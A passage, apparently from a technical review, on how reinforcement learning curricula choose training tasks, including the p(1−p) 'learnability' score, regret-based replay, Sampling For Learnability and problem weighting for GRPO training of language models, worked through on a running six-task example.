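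They criticise this measure and learning progress because a system can calculate them only after training, but must choose what to train on beforehand. They therefore define interestingness as the compression progress that a system can expect from further effort. They also doubt that OMNI's language model can supply this estimate, because what teaches a person something may not teach a machine, and a language model has no special access to the limits of its own understanding.

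To find out whether past progress predicts future progress, they imagine a search for the shortest description of some data that tries more and more complex models. The description gets shorter in sudden drops as the search finds new regularities. Suppose that the last drop came at a complexity of m bits and the search has now reached t bits. Under two general assumptions about what kinds of data are likely, the probability of another drop is roughly

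2^−(t − m)

apart from a correction that depends on the length of the data. Every further bit of fruitless search halves the chance of another discovery. How large the earlier drops were, and how many there were, hardly matters. Curricula based on learning progress do the opposite and rank tasks by the size of recent gains.

The result depends on what the world is like. If short descriptions are more likely than short data, expected progress is considerably higher than under the simplest assumption, but it fades with stagnation in the same way. If data that takes long to compute is very unlikely, the theory predicts almost no further progress. Herrmann and Schmidhuber suspect that in richly structured subjects, such as biology, a long record of discoveries would be a better sign of further progress than their theory implies.

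The theory uses a time scale that no real computer could follow, so the researchers also ran every short program in three simple computing systems, up to 2.3 billion programs in one of them, with a limit of 100,000 steps. The longer an output had gone without a shorter description being found, the less it could still be compressed. These were the outputs of tiny programs, and nobody has yet shown that the rule holds for a neural network learning tasks in a game.

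The rule would not separate tasks B, C and D, because the agent has made progress on all three over the same period. It would need a record of when each improvement happened and a way to tell real improvements from luck. It would drop E, because the agent has never made progress on it.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber want a system to learn to predict its own progress, but they explain that this is hard because each training example can require a full round of training, the answer changes as the agent learns, and it is rarely clear which of the many tasks in a batch produced an improvement. Gaven and colleagues' predictor reduces the computation needed by learning success rates, which every attempt provides data on, but it still measures past progress.

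## The case for tasks solved some of the time, 2023 to 2026

Measuring learning progress requires estimating the success rate at two points in training, and the difference between the estimates is noisy. A simpler rule uses only the current estimate and favours tasks that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails. This is only a rough proxy for how much the agent would improve with practice, but in several tests since 2023 it has outperformed more elaborate scores.

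### Goals reached between 10% and 90% of the time

An early version of this idea comes from Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to reach any position in an area, rewarding it only on arrival. An untrained robot almost never reaches a randomly chosen position, so uniform sampling gives it very little to learn from. They therefore wanted it to practise goals of intermediate difficulty, defined as those it reaches in 10% to 90% of attempts. Any lower limit under 25% and any upper limit above 75% gave basically the same result.

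The goals that meet this condition change as the robot improves, so Florensa and colleagues trained two networks to keep finding them. They called the method Goal GAN, after generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce examples and another learns to tell them from real ones. Each round has four steps:

1. The generator proposes goals, and the system adds some stored goals from earlier rounds so that the robot doesn't forget them.
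2. The robot trains on all of these goals.
3. The system measures the robot's success rate on each goal and labels the goal as suitable or unsuitable.
4. The discriminator learns to recognise suitable goals, and the generator learns to produce goals that the discriminator accepts.

The robot learned faster this way than with uniform sampling, both in an open area and in a U-shaped maze. A version that ignored the labels and imitated all recent goals learned more slowly, so the difficulty condition itself helped. Only about 20% of the generated goals were suitable at any time, but the method did almost as well as an idealised version that drew goals at random and kept only the suitable ones. The idealised version needed orders of magnitude more attempts.

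Florensa and colleagues assumed that if a goal is reachable, some policy reaches it reliably. The coin flip breaks this assumption, so it would stay in the suitable range for ever. Goals with 15% and 50% success rates also count as equally suitable. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* describes another way to find such goals, which is to train several value functions and look for goals on which they disagree, because they agree about goals that the agent always or never reaches.

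### Where p(1−p) comes from

Tzannetos, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, replaced the range with a score. They started from the zone of proximal development, a concept from educational psychology according to which learners progress most on tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard. Their rule, ProCuRL, picks the task with the highest value of

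p × (p* − p)

where p* is the best success rate that any policy could reach on the task. The first factor is the agent's chance of success and the second is its regret.

They derived the rule in two simplified settings that both assume practising one task has no effect on the others. In the more concrete one, each task is a single choice between two actions. The good action succeeds with probability p* and the bad one always fails. The agent learns by REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes an action more likely when a reward follows it.

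- If the agent chooses the good action with probability q, its success rate p is q × p*.
- After a failure, nothing changes.
- After a success, the agent's parameters move towards the ideal ones by 2η(1 − q), where η is the learning rate.

The expected movement is therefore 2ηp(1 − p/p*). If p* is 1 for every task, this is proportional to p(1−p). If p* differs between tasks, the formula and the rule can rank them differently, because the formula divides p by p*.

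The formula measures how far the parameters move, not the gain in success rate. For small steps, the expected gain in success rate is proportional to the square of p(1 − p/p*). With p* at 1, squaring keeps the ranking of tasks the same but increases the differences between them. The expected gain from a task solved half the time is then nearly four times that from a task solved 15% of the time, instead of twice.

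The other setting is more abstract. The agent's success rate moves a fraction α of the way to p* after a success and a smaller fraction β after a failure, so the expected gain is

(p* − p) × (αp + β(1 − p))

Tzannetos and colleagues get their rule by setting α to 1 and β to 0, which assumes that the agent learns the whole task from one success and nothing from a failure. Other values change the best success rate. With p* at 1, the best task is one the agent solves a third of the time if it learns a quarter as much from a failure as from a success, and one it never solves if it learns half as much. So p(1−p) suits agents that learn almost entirely from their successes, as agents with rare, all-or-nothing rewards tend to do.

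Nobody knows p* in advance, so Tzannetos and colleagues set it to 1 for every task. The score becomes p(1−p), the variance of an outcome that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so it measures how inconsistent the agent's results are. For the coin flip, where p* is 0.5, the full rule gives 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0, but the simplified score gives 0.25, the highest possible value. Tzannetos and colleagues suggest estimating p* from the agent's best attempts, but the best attempts at a coin flip are all successes, so the estimate would be 1 again.

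In their experiments, the probability of choosing a task was proportional to exp(β × p(1−p)), where β, now a sampling constant, was 10 or 20. One version measured p with 20 attempts per task, and another used the value function's prediction. The table shows the average reward on two sets of tasks after a million training steps. In the first, the agent steers a point through a gate (100 tasks, 20 runs), and in the second it rearranges a small grid to match a target (24,000 tasks, ten runs). The reward for success is 1.

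| How the agent's tasks were chosen | Gate tasks | Grid tasks | Total simulated steps, in millions (gate, grid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(1−p), from 20 attempts per task | 0.84 | 0.76 | 17.4, 34.2 |
| p(1−p), from the value function | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1, 1 |
| Prioritized Level Replay | 0.69 | 0.70 | 1, 1 |
| Uniform sampling | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1, 1 |
| Favouring high p | 0.50 | 0.11 | 17.1, 22.6 |
| Favouring low p | 0.01 | 0.01 | 37.0, 35.2 |

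The last two rows show that neither factor works alone. In the best row, the attempts used to measure p took many more steps than the training. When Tzannetos and colleagues limited measurement and training together to four million steps on the gate tasks, that method's reward fell to 0.71, the same as the value-function version. The value-function version did not beat replay by more than the margin of error.

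The advantage over uniform sampling depends on the tasks. On the grid tasks, uniform sampling had nearly caught up after two million steps, at 0.90 against 0.91. On a harder set of gate tasks, the value-function version reached 0.49, compared with 0.03 for uniform sampling.

Tzannetos and colleagues also tested scores that peak at success rates other than 50%. On the grid tasks, moving the peak to 83% cut the reward from 0.71 to 0.41, while moving it to 36% made no difference. On the gate tasks, moving the peak to 83% lowered the reward to 0.55, and moving it to 36% lowered it to 0.59. Practising tasks that are too easy therefore did at least as much harm as practising tasks that are somewhat too hard.

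### What the regret scores were selecting

The p(1−p) score attracted more attention after Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked, in *No Regrets*, which tasks regret-based curricula select. They call p(1−p) "learnability", though it only estimates whether practice would help. Their main test environment was JaxNav, in which a simulated wheeled robot finds its way across an 11-metre map using laser distance readings.

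The best agent trained with replay was first run on random levels. A set of 2,500 levels was then assembled from these, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate from 0 to 1. The agent was run again on this set, and its success rates were compared with maximum Monte Carlo and positive value loss, the two usual approximations of regret.

Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with p(1−p), and it rose slightly with the success rate. On levels that can be solved, true regret falls as the success rate rises, so Maximum Monte Carlo tended to rank levels in the wrong order. Positive value loss correlated weakly with p(1−p), but its values varied so much that levels the agent had already mastered often ranked alongside levels it solved half the time.

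With a perfect value function, positive value loss would average p(1−p), as in the earlier calculation for the six tasks. Rutherford and colleagues suspect the value function was the problem. The robot sees only what is near it, so predicting whether it will reach the goal is hard.

They also examined the archives that these methods built up. The table shows averages over the whole of training, from three runs.

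| Levels | Average p(1−p) | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Replay archive, positive value loss | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| Replay archive, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| ACCEL archive, positive value loss | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| ACCEL archive, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Random levels | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| Random levels with the highest p(1−p) | 0.22 | 0.59 |

The last row has a high p(1−p) by construction, so the other rows are more informative. The archives in those rows contained hardly more half-solved levels than a random sample did, and many more levels that the agent had mastered. These curricula spent most of their replay on levels from which the agent had little left to learn.

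### Sampling For Learnability

Their alternative, Sampling For Learnability, doesn't use the value function to choose levels. It repeats these steps:

1. Generate 5,000 random levels and run the current agent on each for 2,000 steps, without training.
2. Calculate p(1−p) for each level from the agent's successes and failures.
3. Store the 1,000 levels with the highest scores.
4. Train for 50 updates. In each update, half of the 256 levels come from the store, drawn uniformly, and the other half are new random levels.
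5. Discard the store and start again.

Rutherford and colleagues adjusted the numbers for each environment. For robot navigation, they stored only 100 levels and trained on nothing else. Sampling more levels in step 1 improved the results, and refreshing the store less often made them worse.

The extra attempts in step 1 are the main overhead. They add only modest overhead on graphics processors, because the simulator runs thousands of levels in parallel and the agent doesn't train on these attempts. In Minigrid, a set of small grid mazes, choosing levels took 2.2 seconds for every 35 seconds of training. With a slow simulator, choosing levels would take a much larger share of the time.

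### Testing agents on their worst levels

Researchers usually test such agents on a few mazes designed by hand. Rutherford and colleagues objected that these mazes are arbitrary and don't test the claim that regret-based curricula prevent severe failures. They proposed a test with three steps:

1. Generate 10,000 random levels that are solvable, and run the agent ten times on each.
2. Pick out the α% of levels on which the agent did worst.
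3. Run the agent on those levels again, and report its average success rate there.

The test measures how badly an agent can fail by averaging its results over the α% of levels where it does worst, so each method faces its own worst levels. In finance, this kind of average is called the conditional value at risk. With α at 100, it is the ordinary average over all levels. A second run corrects for bad luck in the first, as in Gilewicz and colleagues' robot study.

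In single-agent navigation, all methods had similar average success over all 10,000 levels, but Sampling For Learnability did better on the worst α% of levels for a wide range of α. In Minigrid, most methods were about equal on the hand-designed mazes, but Sampling For Learnability was clearly ahead on the worst levels.

The other two environments were a version of JaxNav with four robots and XLand-Minigrid, a grid world with hidden rules inspired by XLand. With four robots, the older curricula did not beat uniform sampling, but Sampling For Learnability beat all of them. Each method had the same number of training updates in that test, but Sampling For Learnability used more computation, taking about 25 hours against 18 for ACCEL. In XLand-Minigrid, it beat both uniform sampling and replay with the same computing time as replay. The levels it chose had fewer rules than average.

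In the single-agent navigation experiments, an oracle method used information that a real curriculum would lack, namely which levels were solvable. It sampled only those levels and scored them by 1 − p, where p is the agent's success rate, so its score was close to true regret. It was the only method to match Sampling For Learnability on both the worst levels and the hand-designed maps. It performed poorly when it could also sample unsolvable levels, because they have p = 0 and get the highest score. The result supports regret as a criterion but not the usual estimates of it. The p(1 − p) score needs no information about which levels are solvable, because unsolvable levels score zero.

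Rutherford and colleagues also tested the score separately from the rest of the method. Replacing maximum Monte Carlo with p(1−p) in replay and ACCEL improved performance, while using positive value loss in Sampling For Learnability made it worse. They also tried giving the same score to every level that the agent solved sometimes but not always, much as Goal GAN does. This did worse than p(1−p) but still beat the older curricula in navigation and XLand-Minigrid, so a good part of the benefit comes from leaving out levels that the agent always or never solves.

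### Scoring the six tasks

The table gives p(1−p) for the six tasks, the share of the agent's practice each would get under ProCuRL's sampling rule with β at 20, and how often each would score exactly zero if the curriculum estimated p from four attempts.

| Task | Success rate | p(1−p) | Share of practice | Chance of a zero score from four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Collect wood | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1% | 81% |
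| B. Collect five pieces of wood | 0.75 | 0.19 | 19% | 32% |
| C. Make a stone pickaxe | 0.15 | 0.13 | 6% | 52% |
| D. Collect wood, then place a table | 0.85 | 0.13 | 6% | 52% |
| E. Find a diamond | 0 | 0 | Under 1% | 100% |
| F. Guess a hidden coin flip | 0.50 | 0.25 | 67% | 13% |

The coin flip would take two thirds of the practice. Rutherford and colleagues say that their method applies only to deterministic environments with two outcomes, success and failure. There, attempts at the same level can differ only because the agent acts differently, which training can change. But if the random seed fixes the hidden coin's outcome, the environment is deterministic and the task still scores 0.25.

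The p(1−p) score works better on tasks with hidden answers when there are more possible answers. In Beukman and colleagues' lever game, an agent that can't see the correct lever picks it once in 64 attempts on average, so the task scores only 0.015. A curriculum based on p(1−p) would mostly skip the tasks that the regret-based curriculum got stuck on.

C and D get the same score, although the agent nearly always fails at C and nearly always succeeds at D. True regret would put C far ahead. Rutherford and colleagues' experiments don't settle whether it is better to favor tasks with success rates above or below one half. When they tried scores that peaked at different success rates in navigation, the one that peaked at 0.6 worked best. A score that fell steadily as p rose, like regret, did about as well as p(1−p) in navigation but did poorly in XLand-Minigrid. A score that rose with p did much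 worse in navigation but came closest to p(1−p) in XLand-Minigrid. Only p(1−p) did well in both.

Estimating the score from a few attempts also makes it too low. If a curriculum makes n attempts and uses the observed success rate in place of p, the average result is

p(1−p) × (1 − 1/n)

because the square of an estimate is on average larger than the square of the true value, here by p(1−p)/n. With one attempt the score is always zero. With four attempts it averages three quarters of the true value, and with 20 attempts 95%.

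If every task gets the same number of attempts, the bias doesn't change the ranking of the averages. But Sampling For Learnability runs every level for the same number of steps, so levels with long episodes get fewer attempts. In 2,000 steps, a level with 500-step episodes gets four attempts and one with 100-step episodes gets 20. If the agent solves the long level half the time and the short one 70% of the time, their average scores are 0.19 and 0.20, so the short level ranks higher although its true score is lower. Multiplying each score by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of attempts, removes the bias but not the noise. Four attempts at C would all fail half the time, and the pickaxe would then get a score of zero, the same as an impossible task.

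### A game with a convergence guarantee

Sampling For Learnability worked in tests, but no theory predicts where its training ends up. PAIRED's guarantee holds only if training reaches an equilibrium. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* simplifies the game enough to prove that training converges.

The framework replaces the network that generates levels with a list of probabilities, one for each level in a stored set. If yᵢ is the probability of level i and sᵢ is its score, the curriculum tries to maximise

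Σ yᵢsᵢ + α × entropy(y)

where entropy(y) = −Σ yᵢ log yᵢ is largest when all levels are equally likely. Without the entropy term, the curriculum would put all its probability on the highest-scoring level. With it, there is exactly one best set of probabilities for any given agent. If nothing else restricts the probabilities, yᵢ is proportional to exp(sᵢ/α), which is ProCuRL's sampling rule with β = 1/α. In some of the framework's experiments α was 0.05, which corresponds to a β of 20.

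The method adjusts the probabilities in much larger steps than it adjusts the agent's weights, so the curriculum can keep up with the agent. The researchers proved that, after a limited number of steps, training passes through a local optimum, meaning a policy that small changes to the weights cannot noticeably improve, even when the curriculum responds in the best way. This policy may not be the last one in the run. The proof assumes a fixed set of levels and a simple learning algorithm, whereas the experiments used a more complex algorithm and usually replaced low-scoring levels with new ones.

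The guarantee doesn't cover p(1−p), because it requires the agent and the curriculum to have exactly opposite objectives, as they do when the score is regret. An agent trained to minimise p(1−p) could do so by failing every time. In practice the agent maximises its return while the curriculum maximises p(1−p), and the researchers leave the theory of this case to future work. The framework does provide a principled way to turn p(1−p) scores into probabilities.

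They also extended the score to tasks with more than two outcomes by treating it as a variance. The new score is the standard deviation of the agent's returns on a level, multiplied by the height of a bell curve at the level's average return. The curve is centred on the average return over all stored levels. The curve is needed because, in several environments, returns also varied widely on levels where the agent did very badly.

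For the six tasks, this score still ranks the coin flip first. C and D no longer tie. D now scores higher (0.27 against 0.22) because its success rate is closer to the average of all six.

The experiments used ten runs per method in three environments. In Minigrid, where the exact regret can be calculated, the framework did best on the worst levels by a wide margin when it used regret as the score. In XLand-Minigrid, where regret cannot be calculated, the framework solved considerably more levels than earlier methods, but only with p(1−p) as the score, not positive value loss. It took about 3.5 hours per run there, compared with 9.3 for Sampling For Learnability and 2.8 for replay. In Craftax, the extended score beat replay with maximum Monte Carlo, and it worked about equally well in the framework and in Sampling For Learnability.

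The results from Minigrid and the navigation oracle suggest that p(1−p) has done well mainly because the available estimates of regret are poor. When the exact regret is known, it can be a better score than p(1−p).

### When the learner stops learning

A good score can't help an agent that has lost its ability to learn. A known problem in deep reinforcement learning is that, after long training, a network's weights grow large, its internal representations become less varied, and further experience has less effect. In *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in agents trained with curricula like those above.

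They used Kinetix, which generates two-dimensional physics puzzles from shapes, joints and thrusters. Its small levels have up to seven shapes and one joint, and its large levels have up to 16 shapes and six joints. They trained agents with replay for two billion steps, in five runs per setting. The agents did worst on the large levels, where their weights grew the most and their value functions got worse at predicting which situations would turn out better. Rutherford and colleagues had suspected this kind of failure, which directly affects any score calculated from the value function.

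On the large levels, replay kept giving high priority to levels with a low success rate and a low p(1−p). Obando-Ceron and colleagues measured priority by positive value loss, but their list of settings gives maximum Monte Carlo as the replay score, so the quantity they plotted may not have determined which levels the agent replayed. They suggest that the levels themselves may still have been useful, but that the agent may have become less able to learn from them.

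To test this, they changed the learner and left the curriculum alone. From a range of known remedies, they chose two that had worked well on small levels:

- Weight clipping limits the size of the value network's weights after every update.
- Categorical value prediction has the network spread its forecast over 51 ranges of possible values, instead of giving one number, so that a few very large errors distort training less.

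Together, the two changes raised success rates and returns under replay, Sampling For Learnability, ACCEL and uniform sampling, with the same number of simulated steps. On the large levels, most of the improvement under replay came from weight clipping. When training on the small levels continued from two to five billion steps, the ordinary agent's return declined while the stabilised agent's kept rising.

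The changes also altered which levels replay chose, because replay's scores depend on the agent. The average p(1−p) of the replayed levels stayed about the same in the small setting, rose in the medium one, and fell late in training in the large one, although the stabilised agents did better in all three. So a curriculum's average p(1−p) doesn't reliably show how much its agent is learning.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues do not claim that growing weights caused the poor results, and they tested only one benchmark and one learning algorithm, PPO. But the improvement under uniform sampling shows that the learner limited performance even when levels were not chosen by a score. Similarly, in XLand, a fresh network overtook an older one that kept training on the same kind of filtered tasks.

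This complicates comparisons between criteria, even when every curriculum gets the same learner and budget. Suppose two scores choose equally useful tasks, but one leads to larger errors in the value function, and so to faster growth in the weights. The agent trained with that score will end up weaker, and the score will seem to have chosen worse tasks. The result can also change between two billion and five billion steps if one agent has stopped learning and the other has not.

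In Kinetix, stabilising the learner helped some curricula more than others. A ranking of curricula is therefore more convincing if it holds for both an ordinary and a stabilised learner, and at more than one length of training. Rutherford and colleagues trained every method with PPO and without these two remedies, so it isn't clear how much of Sampling For Learnability's lead over replay came from choosing better levels and how much from keeping the network in better condition.

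## Weighting training problems for language models, 2025 and 2026

Since 2025, researchers have also used the p(1−p) score to train language models on mathematics, logic and programming. Each task is a problem whose answer a program can check. An attempt is one complete written answer, which earns a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. Training pools often hold tens of thousands of problems, and the model writes several answers to each one it practises, so a poor choice of problems wastes a lot of computation.

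### Why some groups of answers teach nothing

Many of these systems use GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which needs no value function. As *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* explains, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and each answer gets an advantage of

(reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

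Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from those answers.

For a problem with success rate p, the chance that n attempts give a mixed group is

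1 − pⁿ − (1−p)ⁿ

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each of eight attempts, the chance of getting both successes and failures is about 99% at p = 0.5, 73% at p = 0.15 and 34% at p = 0.05. The chance is also about 34% at p = 0.95, because swapping successes and failures doesn't change it.

Real pools contain many problems that a model almost always fails or almost always solves. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, gave 37,970 competition-style mathematics problems to Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Before training, the model failed all eight attempts on 34.3% of the problems and succeeded every time on 17.1%. Uniform sampling therefore wastes about half of its answers. Increasing the group size helps only slowly, because many problems have success rates very near 0 or 1. During training with uniform sampling, the answers were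 all correct or all wrong in 62% of groups of four and in 31% of groups of 32.

### Training on the problems with the highest p(1−p)

Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, brought the p(1−p) score to language models. At every training step, their method does the following:

1. It draws four times as many problems as the step needs.
2. The model writes eight answers to each, and the method calculates p(1−p) from the results.
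3. The model trains on the quarter of the problems with the highest scores.

They re-estimate the scores at every step. When they kept a store of high-scoring problems and refreshed it only occasionally, as Rutherford and colleagues did for robots, the language models overfitted badly.

They also gave a theoretical argument based on the expected gain in reward after a small training step. This gain is roughly proportional to the squared length of the gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights. They proved that, assuming certain quantities are uncorrelated, this squared length is at most p(1−p) times a factor that depends on the model. The earlier derivation of the score covered only a much simpler learner. But the new result is an upper bound, so a problem with a high score can still produce a small gain.

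Foster and colleagues point out that the argument has a gap when applied to GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation gives every mixed group the same sum of squared advantages, so the ceiling no longer depends on p. The sum of the absolute advantages still depends somewhat on p. For eight attempts, it is 5.3 if one answer is correct and 8 if four are, compared with 1.75 and 4 without the division. Several attempts to reproduce the training of DeepSeek's R1-Zero model worked better without the division.

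The results in the first four rows of the table come from Rho-Math-1B, a model with a billion parameters, and those in the last row come from Qwen2.5-1.5B. VinePPO is a version of the PPO algorithm that estimates the value of a partly written answer by having the model finish it many times.

| Algorithm and training problems | Test accuracy, original method | Test accuracy with p(1−p) | Reduction in steps needed to match the original's best |
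|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, competition mathematics (MATH) | 19.1% | 21.8% | 2.5 times |
| PPO, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 51.1% | 53.2% | 1.9 times |
| VinePPO, MATH | 22.8% | 24.9% | 3.2 times |
| VinePPO, GSM8K | 53.2% | 55.9% | 3.3 times |
| GRPO, 57,000 mixed mathematics problems | 35.5% | 37.1% | 1.5 times |

Training takes fewer steps, but each step requires more answers. For PPO, the extra answers lengthened a step from 220 to 280 seconds, so cutting the number of steps by a factor of 2.5 roughly halved the total time. For GRPO, the model generated four times as many answers per step and cut the number of steps by a factor of 1.5, so it needed about 2.7 times as many answers in total to reach the same accuracy.

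Training on problems with high p(1−p) barely improved the test accuracy of Oat-Zero-1.5B, a model that had already gone through heavy reinforcement learning, even though plenty of such problems remained. Foster and colleagues suggest that the model may have run out of capacity, begun to overfit or forgotten old problems while learning new ones. On GSM8K, accuracy on the training problems approached 95% while test accuracy stayed below 60%, and using the p(1−p) score did not change the ratio between them. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't measure whether a question is worth learning.

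### Predicting which problems will give mixed groups

Foster and colleagues discard three quarters of the answers after the model has written them. Other methods predict each problem's success rate beforehand. *BOTS* (2025) keeps a probability distribution over each problem's success rate, samples a rate from each distribution, and favours problems whose sampled rate is close to a target, normally 50%. Sampled rates vary more for problems with little evidence, so the method sometimes selects those problems and improves its estimates for them.

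Koyluoglu's method, TSC, sorts the problems into nine bins by how many of eight attempts the untrained model gets right. For each bin, rather than each problem, it estimates the current spread of rewards within a group, which is √(p(1−p)) for all-or-nothing rewards, and records how uncertain the estimate is. To choose a problem, it draws a plausible spread for every bin, takes the bin with the highest draw and picks a problem from it at random. The uncertainty grows for bins it hasn't used, so TSC eventually tries them again.

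Koyluoglu compared TSC with uniform sampling on Qwen3-1.7B in ten settings. These varied the number of answers the model wrote at each training step, from 16 to 128, and how they were split between more problems and more answers per problem. Each method used its best learning rate, with two runs per setting. Uniform sampling raised accuracy from 37.5% to at most 41.6%, and TSC reached 42.9%. However, TSC was ahead in only seven of the ten settings and was 1.4 points behind in the smallest. Its average lead over all ten was 0.64 points. Comparing the methods in only one setting could therefore have made TSC look much better or worse.

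TSC removed between 55% and 96% of the all-alike groups, but the share removed did not correlate with the gain in accuracy. The variety of difficulty among the problems in a training step predicted the gain well (r = 0.88). However, forcing more variety raised accuracy much less than this correlation implied, so variety may not be the cause. The gains came from the model solving problems more reliably. It solved 15.1% of the test problems in all 16 attempts after TSC, compared with 14.2% after uniform sampling, but the number it solved at least once did not increase.

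DAPO, a training recipe that discards groups whose answers all score the same and generates more until the batch is full, matched TSC's accuracy but needed 2.1 times as many answers. This count excludes the 303,760 answers TSC used to sort the problem pool into bins by difficulty, more than nine times as many as the longest run in the main comparison generated. TSC saves computation only if many runs share the bins or if an estimate of difficulty that takes less computation works as well.

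### Two tests with less encouraging results

*DataFlex-RL* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven methods of selecting or reweighting data on a seven-billion-parameter model, with twelve matched pairs of training runs for each method. Ordinary GRPO with uniform sampling raised average accuracy on mathematics, logic and science from 42.0% to 49.8%. None of the eight methods that discarded or reweighted answers reliably improved on this. The other three methods changed the mix of subjects, and none of them, including one based on learning progress, reliably beat a fixed equal mix.

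This is only weak evidence against p(1−p), because the eight methods acted after the model had written its answers and did not replace what they removed. A group whose answers are all correct or all wrong already has zero advantages, so discarding it changes almost nothing. One filter kept only groups with two or three correct answers out of five, so it mainly discarded useful groups with one or four. The study is stronger evidence against claims based on a few runs, since the method that led after three runs fell below uniform sampling after twelve.

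A second test, in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (Li, Chen and Lu, 2026), varied the difficulty of the problems selected to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. When the model always trained on problems it currently solved three to five times out of eight, its best test accuracy was 64.5%, against 64.4% for ordinary GRPO. When it moved through progressively harder problems, its test accuracy reached 65.9% while it trained on those it solved two to four times out of eight, then fell to 64.1% after it moved to those it solved one to three times.

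This order held in all three runs, although the best gain over the fixed-difficulty version was only about 19 more correct answers on the 1,319 test problems. Half-solved problems nearly always give mixed groups, so always training on them should have done best if mixed groups were all that mattered.

### Similar success rates, different responses to training

The p(1−p) score gives two problems the same weight if the model solves them equally often, even if practice improves its success on only one. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in *Beyond Solvability* by training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on 2,048 randomly drawn mathematics problems. Training lasted 20 epochs, or passes through the set, with 16 attempts at each problem per epoch. They then sorted the problems by the shape of their learning curves. The gain in the table is the average success rate late in training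 minus the average early on.

| Shape of the curve | Main criterion | Share of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | Gain above 0.4 on a fairly regular curve | 10% |
| Gradual rise | Gain between 0.15 and 0.4, or an uneven curve | 19% |
| Flat or noisy | Gain between −0.05 and 0.15 | 12% |
| Mastered from the start | Early success rate above 0.9 | 32% |
| Never learned | Late success rate below 0.1 | 26% |
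| Decline | Gain below −0.05 | 1% |

To check that the shapes were not accidents of one run, Zhou and colleagues trained the model separately on two sets of 512 problems that had 256 in common. They compared the labels of the shared problems using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa for the six shapes was 0.776, and 0.762 for another model, Llama-3.2-3B. Some of this agreement is probably easy to get, since more than half the problems are ones the model nearly always or almost never solves.

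They called the first three groups, 41% of the problems, learnable. Training on these alone reached the same accuracy as training on the full set, about 41%, in 3.6 times fewer steps. This doesn't show that learning curves are more informative than success rates, because about 99% of the excluded problems were mastered from the start or never learned, and a filter based on ordinary success rates would remove most of them too. The learnable set also included the problems with flat curves, on which the model improved little or not at all. Finding the set took a full 20-epoch run, so this experiment saved no computation.

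### The score and the probe run

Zhou and colleagues' practical method, TRAJVAL, estimates each problem's gain from a shorter run. It has four steps:

1. Train a copy of the model for 20 epochs on a random probe set of 512 problems, about 3% of the pool.
2. Test the original model and the trained copy on every problem in the pool, which gives an early and a late success rate for each.
3. Score each problem by (1 − early rate) × max(0, late rate − early rate).
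4. Raise the score to the power 0.3, replace any result below 0.05 with 0.05, and use it as the problem's sampling weight in the main run.

The first factor in the score is the room left for improvement (the headroom), and the second is the gain, with losses counted as zero. The power in the last step keeps a few high-scoring problems from getting most of the practice.

The copy never trained on 97% of the pool, so its gains on those problems come from practice on others. TRAJVAL therefore measures how practice on one task affects success at another, which earlier learning-progress methods mostly ignored. A high score shows that a problem benefits from other practice, but not whether training on that problem would help with others. Zhou and colleagues checked their shortcut against the full run and found rank correlations of 0.94 for the early success rates and 0.88 for the late ones. These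 correlations are for the rates themselves, whereas the score depends on the difference between them, which is noisier.

The table gives the score for each of the six tasks, calculated from the earlier and current success rates in the first section. It also gives the chance that eight attempts at the current rate include both successes and failures.

| Task | Chance of a mixed group | TRAJVAL score | Share of practice |
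|---|---|---|---|
| A. Collect wood | 34% | 0 | 4% |
| B. Collect five pieces of wood | 90% | 0.06 | 32% |
| C. Make a stone pickaxe | 73% | 0.095 | 37% |
| D. Collect wood, then place a table | 73% | 0.01 | 19% |
| E. Find a diamond | 0% | 0 | 4% |
| F. Guess a hidden coin flip | 99% | 0 | 4% |

C and D have the same chance of a mixed group and the same p(1−p), but C scores nearly ten times as high as D because the agent has gained more on it and has more left to gain. The coin flip drops from first place under p(1−p) to zero. E gets its 4% only because of the minimum weight.

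This assumes exact success rates. If the method estimates each of the coin flip's two rates from 16 attempts, luck produces an apparent gain 43% of the time, and the method never subtracts the apparent losses. The coin flip's average score is then about 0.04, closer to B's score than to D's.

### Controlling for the initial success rate

Zhou and colleagues' best evidence that success rate does not fully show a problem's value for training comes from a controlled comparison. They divided a pool of problems into three parts by initial success rate, then split each part into halves with high and low gains but the same average initial rate. They trained a separate model on each half. The high-gain half gave better results in all three parts, for both mathematics and logic.

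The largest difference was for mathematics problems that the untrained model solved only 0.2% of the time on average. Training on the high-gain half reached a peak test accuracy of 43.4%, against 33.8% for the low-gain half. Averaged over all of training, the difference was much smaller, 35.5% against 33.8%. In the other two parts of the mathematics pool, the peaks differed by 3.0 and 1.1 points.

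So the initial success rate is not enough to value a problem. An up-to-date rate might still capture much of the difference, because the success rate on a high-gain problem soon rises and the problem starts to produce mixed groups. TRAJVAL has an advantage at the start, when no method based on success rates can distinguish between two problems that the model never solves.

### How much TRAJVAL gains

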